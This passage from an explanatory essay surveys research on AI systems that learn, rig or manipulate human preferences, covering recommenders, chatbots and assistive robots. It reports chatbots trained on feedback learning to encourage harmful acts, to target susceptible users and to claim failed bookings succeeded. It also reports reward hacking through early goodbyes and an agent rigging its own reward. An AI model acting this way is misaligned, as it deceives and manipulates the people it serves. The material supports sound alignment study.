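A learning process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h), from any point in the interaction onward, does not depend on the agent's policy. The child's process is riggable because one policy leads to the banker's reward function and the other to the doctor's.

A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The reward function then depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change:

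P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ) P(μ|h),

where μ ranges over the possible worlds. If the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one reveals the same fact.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent may still be able to manipulate an unriggable one. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent's reward is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

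Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. An agent that must maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its instructions. If the instructions are whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write them itself. If they are what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing in it no longer helps. In general, the designer chooses a default policy π₀ and defines

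P(R|μ) = Σ_h P(h|π₀,μ) P(R|h).

The agent can act differently from π₀, but its reward function is the one that π₀ would have led it to learn.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, where an agent could collect money or a stethoscope and could ask either parent for advice. The default policy was to visit the mother. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and went for the money. Its expected score was 4.9 under its unresolved mixture of rewards, but its score under the doctor's reward function was −0.1. The counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by design, because they define the mother's answer as correct.

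The remedy also requires the designer to decide much in advance, including what counts as asking, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback for an assistant whose user may have good reasons to correct it.

### When the person's reward function changes

The counterfactual remedy uses what the person would have wanted without the agent. But people's preferences also change for good reasons, and an assistant may be one of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by adding the person's cognitive state θ to the state of the world. It includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an outcome. The transition function

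T(s′,θ′|s,θ,a)

gives the probability of the next state s′ and cognitive state θ′ after the system takes action a. The reward R_θ(s,a,s′) depends on θ, so the same step can be good for the person as they are now and bad for the person they become.

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first one he sees scores −100, and each later one scores +100 because he now likes them. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

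By Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it changes how θ develops compared with doing nothing. The system doesn't have to represent Bob's mind or intend to change it, and the change doesn't have to be bad.

They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Judgement that counts | Main weakness |
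|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Can favour making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores their earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person unhappy |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving that development, and can still reward influence |
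| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if θ develops as it would without the system | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later steps | Can still reward influence that pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | The one that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to decide what is good for the person |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

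The initial-reward objective can be unsafe even though the system gains nothing by changing the standard used to judge it. Suppose a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, then keeps him writing after he has come to dislike it.

Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead gains nothing from Bob's later enthusiasm. But it may show people clickbait, which gets a click now and makes them trust the recommendations less later. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account.

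Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every possible θ and how each one changes. Even then, each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious in some cases. Bob's numbers could also fit a change that most people would welcome, so mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable.

### Recommenders that shift simulated preferences

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a recommender would act on such an incentive. It simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, and an item engaged a user more the closer its direction was to theirs. The users' preferences began near 130 degrees, and they gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users chose less randomly when their preferences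 were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them there.

The researchers compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. They then used three sets of preferences to rate the items users chose: the users' current preferences, their initial ones, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

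| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning on all three ratings | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by drawing users toward one region of the circle. The items they chose there had no value under their original preferences. Including all three ratings in the objective largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by 30 per cent.

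A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 recorded sequences of ten interactions each and predict how they would change. A recommender trained on all three ratings, with the network simulating the user, scored a total of 15.52 with the true users, compared with 3.36 for one trained on engagement alone. The network's estimate for the second recommender was 7.17, more than twice its true score, so a company that relied on the network would have ranked the two correctly but underestimated the harm done by the second.

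The simulation shows that an incentive to influence users can change what a recommender does. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed recommender trained this way, by reinforcement learning from users' behaviour. In live tests, this raised watch time by 0.610 per cent, compared with 0.537 per cent for training on a learned reward model. The report argues that direct feedback reflects real preferences and so reduces reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the designer wanted. Direct feedback may well avoid a reward model's errors, but watch time can't show whether the system has shifted its users' preferences. In the simulation, the recommender that shifted preferences most also had the highest engagement.

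### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

A chatbot can increase its ratings by changing users or by finding those who already reward bad answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, which were also language models. Starting from a safety-trained chatbot, they repeatedly collected conversations and trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones. The conversations had one or two turns and were of four kinds:

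- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful and rated encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, which users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim success or talk them out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful and gave better ratings later if they did it. The chatbot learned to make this more likely.
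- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree with extreme views.

In another test, only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and give them that encouragement, while still giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible. The chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no worse after this training.

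Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce harmful encouragement but improved the test scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases, but in the booking task it led to subtler attempts to discourage the trip instead of false claims of success.

Only the advice task clearly involves changing the user to get a better rating, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that its feedback rule is unrealistic. In the therapy task, the chatbot mostly exploits preferences that users already have. Running the experiment on real people would raise ethical problems, so the study shows what this training can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users reward them.

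Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users give to about one message in a thousand. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight on these reactions increased them by 9.7 per cent and a larger weight by 28 per cent. Helpfulness scores, measured separately, fell by 4 and 16 per cent respectively.

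The chatbot also began to say goodbye too early. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 and 2.8 per cent. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the training rewarded messages that sound like endings. This is reward hacking with real users, but it isn't evidence that the users' preferences changed.

Flattering answers can change people, at least briefly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than humans did. Short conversations with a flattering model made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. People also trusted such models more, so their ratings could reinforce the flattery. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, cites OpenAI's rollbacks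 of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not rare.

Human ratings may not be the main cause, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Many of these cases involved valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so the result depends on who gives the ratings and what they are asked to judge.

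Adding a matching user profile just before the question had a clearer effect, increasing inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Each model answered one fixed message, so this measures how models respond to a user, not how the user changes afterwards. It does suggest that a model can target a user without further training on that person's reactions.

### Changing how people express their preferences

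Designers can also influence people deliberately so that their answers fit the learner's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who compared short paths through a delivery game. A common preference model assumes that

P(path 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(2) − r(1)]),

where r is the total reward collected along each path. This is the Boltzmann model applied to two options. Another model replaces r with minus the regret, a measure of how far the decisions on a path fall short of the best ones. A path that collects several coins may have the higher reward so far, while one that heads straight for the destination has the lower regret.

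The researchers taught everyone how the game awarded points, then tried three ways to make their choices fit one model or the other:

| Intervention | People per condition | Fit to the reward model | Fit to the regret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant score beside each path | 39–43 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to use that score | 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.01) |
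| Give the same training, then switch to a new game | 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | No clear difference |
| Reword the question | 9 | Better (p < 0.05) | No significant difference |

Showing people the scores is impossible in practice because it requires the reward function that the learner is trying to find. The other methods don't require it, but making people fit the model didn't always help the learner. Reward functions learned from people trained to use the total reward in the original game were worse than those learned from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem with the total-reward model. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question designed for a third model significantly shifted answers toward the regret model instead.

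The aim was to change how people express preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That distinction was clear in the game because the points stayed fixed, but it's less clear when someone is still deciding what they want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, and conclude that asking is itself an intervention. So a question about "better decision-making" might change what a person values as well as how they answer.

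### Where the parallel with shared autonomy holds

When a robot starts helping someone steer an arm toward a cup, the person's commands change, but they usually still want that cup. So if the robot's likelihood is correct, its belief about the goal is uninfluenceable. The goal is a fact about the person that the robot can discover, and the robot's own actions cancel out of the update, as the earlier derivation showed.

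A fixed user model can make the same process riggable. In the earlier example with objects A and B, people often brake when the robot moves fast toward the one they want. Suppose half of users want each object, and take the average probability that the model gives B after one command:

| What the robot does first | Fixed user model | Correct likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 50% | 50% |
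| Moves fast toward A | 69% | 50% |
| Moves fast toward B | 31% | 50% |

The robot's movements can shift its average estimate of the person's goal even when that goal stays the same, so the estimate is riggable. A robot using hindsight optimization may keep misreading the person, but it has no reason to rig the estimate, because it chooses the movement that best suits its current belief without considering the effect on its later estimates.

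A robot can have an incentive to influence its users' commands if its reward depends on its own estimate of what they want. Suppose a trial earns 10 points times the estimated probability of B if the robot fetches B, and 1 point times the estimated probability of A if it fetches A. Fetching B then scores higher after any single command. The expected score is 5 points if the robot stands still first, but 6.9 if it first lunges toward A, because the model incorrectly counts people's reactions to the lunge as evidence that they want B. Reinforcement learning from real interactions could teach the robot to lunge. It would then bring B to every user, including the half who still want A.

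A robot that planned with the fixed user model wouldn't find the trick, because that model predicts an average of 50 per cent whatever the robot does. The incentive requires an estimate that the robot can distort, a reward that depends on it, and a training or planning method that captures how people actually react. Similarly, the goodbye messages in Han and colleagues' study attracted more hearts, but those hearts didn't show that people wanted the conversation to end.

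The parallel with Bob is closer when the robot changes the goal itself. In the bottle study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, some people adopted the robot's choice. Tian and colleagues' simulated robot learned to change which tray people wanted because this improved its task reward. After such a change, a robot can correctly estimate a person's current goal even though it has displaced the original one.

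### Which remedies carry over

Recommender systems have an equivalent of assistance-aware user models. A click depends on what else was on the screen, so the choice model in the recommender study includes the displayed items. This helps the learner interpret the click, just as including a robot's motion helps it interpret a user's push, but it doesn't stop the recommender from changing the preferences it measures.

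Switching off the system is also less useful when preferences can change. A few unassisted commands can reveal which cup someone wants if they still want the same one, but a day of random videos won't restore a taste that months of recommendations have changed. To measure the influence, a company would need a comparable group of people who hadn't used the recommender. Gradually giving old evidence less weight helps a robot follow a user who changes their mind, but it would also make a recommender follow a shift that it had caused.

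A robot can use the counterfactual remedy by asking for the person's goal before it moves and keeping that answer, which its later movements cannot change. But the person needs a way to correct a mistake or choose something else. A button for changing the goal would allow this, although a robot that had already pulled the arm toward another cup could still influence whether the person pressed it.

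Designers can also keep the robot's estimate out of its training reward by assigning goals in training trials and scoring the robot on whether it reaches them. Asking users afterwards whether they got what they wanted is more realistic, but it amounts to the final-reward objective. A user the robot had persuaded to take a different cup might call the trial a success.

The penalty in the recommender study suggests a check for free choices: a researcher could compare which objects people take with and without assistance. If 50 per cent choose the nearer cup without the robot's help and 70 per cent choose it with help, the robot is affecting the outcome. The figures wouldn't show whether the robot was steering people or making an easy choice easier, so the designer would still have to ask the people who chose.

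A robot's users could also train to fit the user model by practising a steady push toward their goal even while the robot is helping. This would make the stationarity assumption more accurate, but they would have to give up resting, one of the main benefits of assistance, and braking, which they may need for safety. For someone who tires easily, improving the user model would be better than this training.

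### Whether steering a user can be legitimate help

Kanwal and Tran argue that designers can't avoid shaping preferences and should therefore govern how they do it. Schools deliberately teach children to value fairness, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Kanwal and Tran's conditions for acceptable influence include that people endorse the change on reflection, that it rests on sound information, and that there are limits on manipulation. A robot has to change its user to teach them to steer, and Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

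But the influence may itself produce the endorsement. Bob approves of conspiracy theories once he believes them. A person who depends on a robot arm may accept its choice because resisting is tiring, then decide the choice was good enough. The robot may be wrong about what is better, and its designers may benefit from goals that are easier to reach.

It helps to separate what someone wants from how they plan to get it. A person who heads for a full tray probably wants to put the object down somewhere suitable, so directing them to an empty tray serves their goal. A person who wants the far cup because it's theirs gains nothing if the robot makes them settle for the near one. But both people may give the same commands, so a robot that infers goals from commands can't always tell the two cases apart.

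Teaching someone how the arm moves has the advantage that the lesson is factual, and an unassisted trial can show whether they have learned it. But Tian and colleagues' robot taught by exaggerating the arm's drift, which temporarily gave people false evidence. Telling them about the exaggeration in advance would respect their choice, even if it made the lesson less effective.

The ParetoUD objective gives a partial test, but its baseline is having no robot. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds alone, 20 with ordinary help and 40 with a robot that also teaches. Suppose also that before the lesson the person cares only about time, and afterwards about both time and skill. The teaching robot passes, even though it takes 20 seconds longer than ordinary help to give a lesson the person may not have wanted. Rather than steer the person towards a different goal, the robot can usually just tell them that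 the tray is full and let them choose another.
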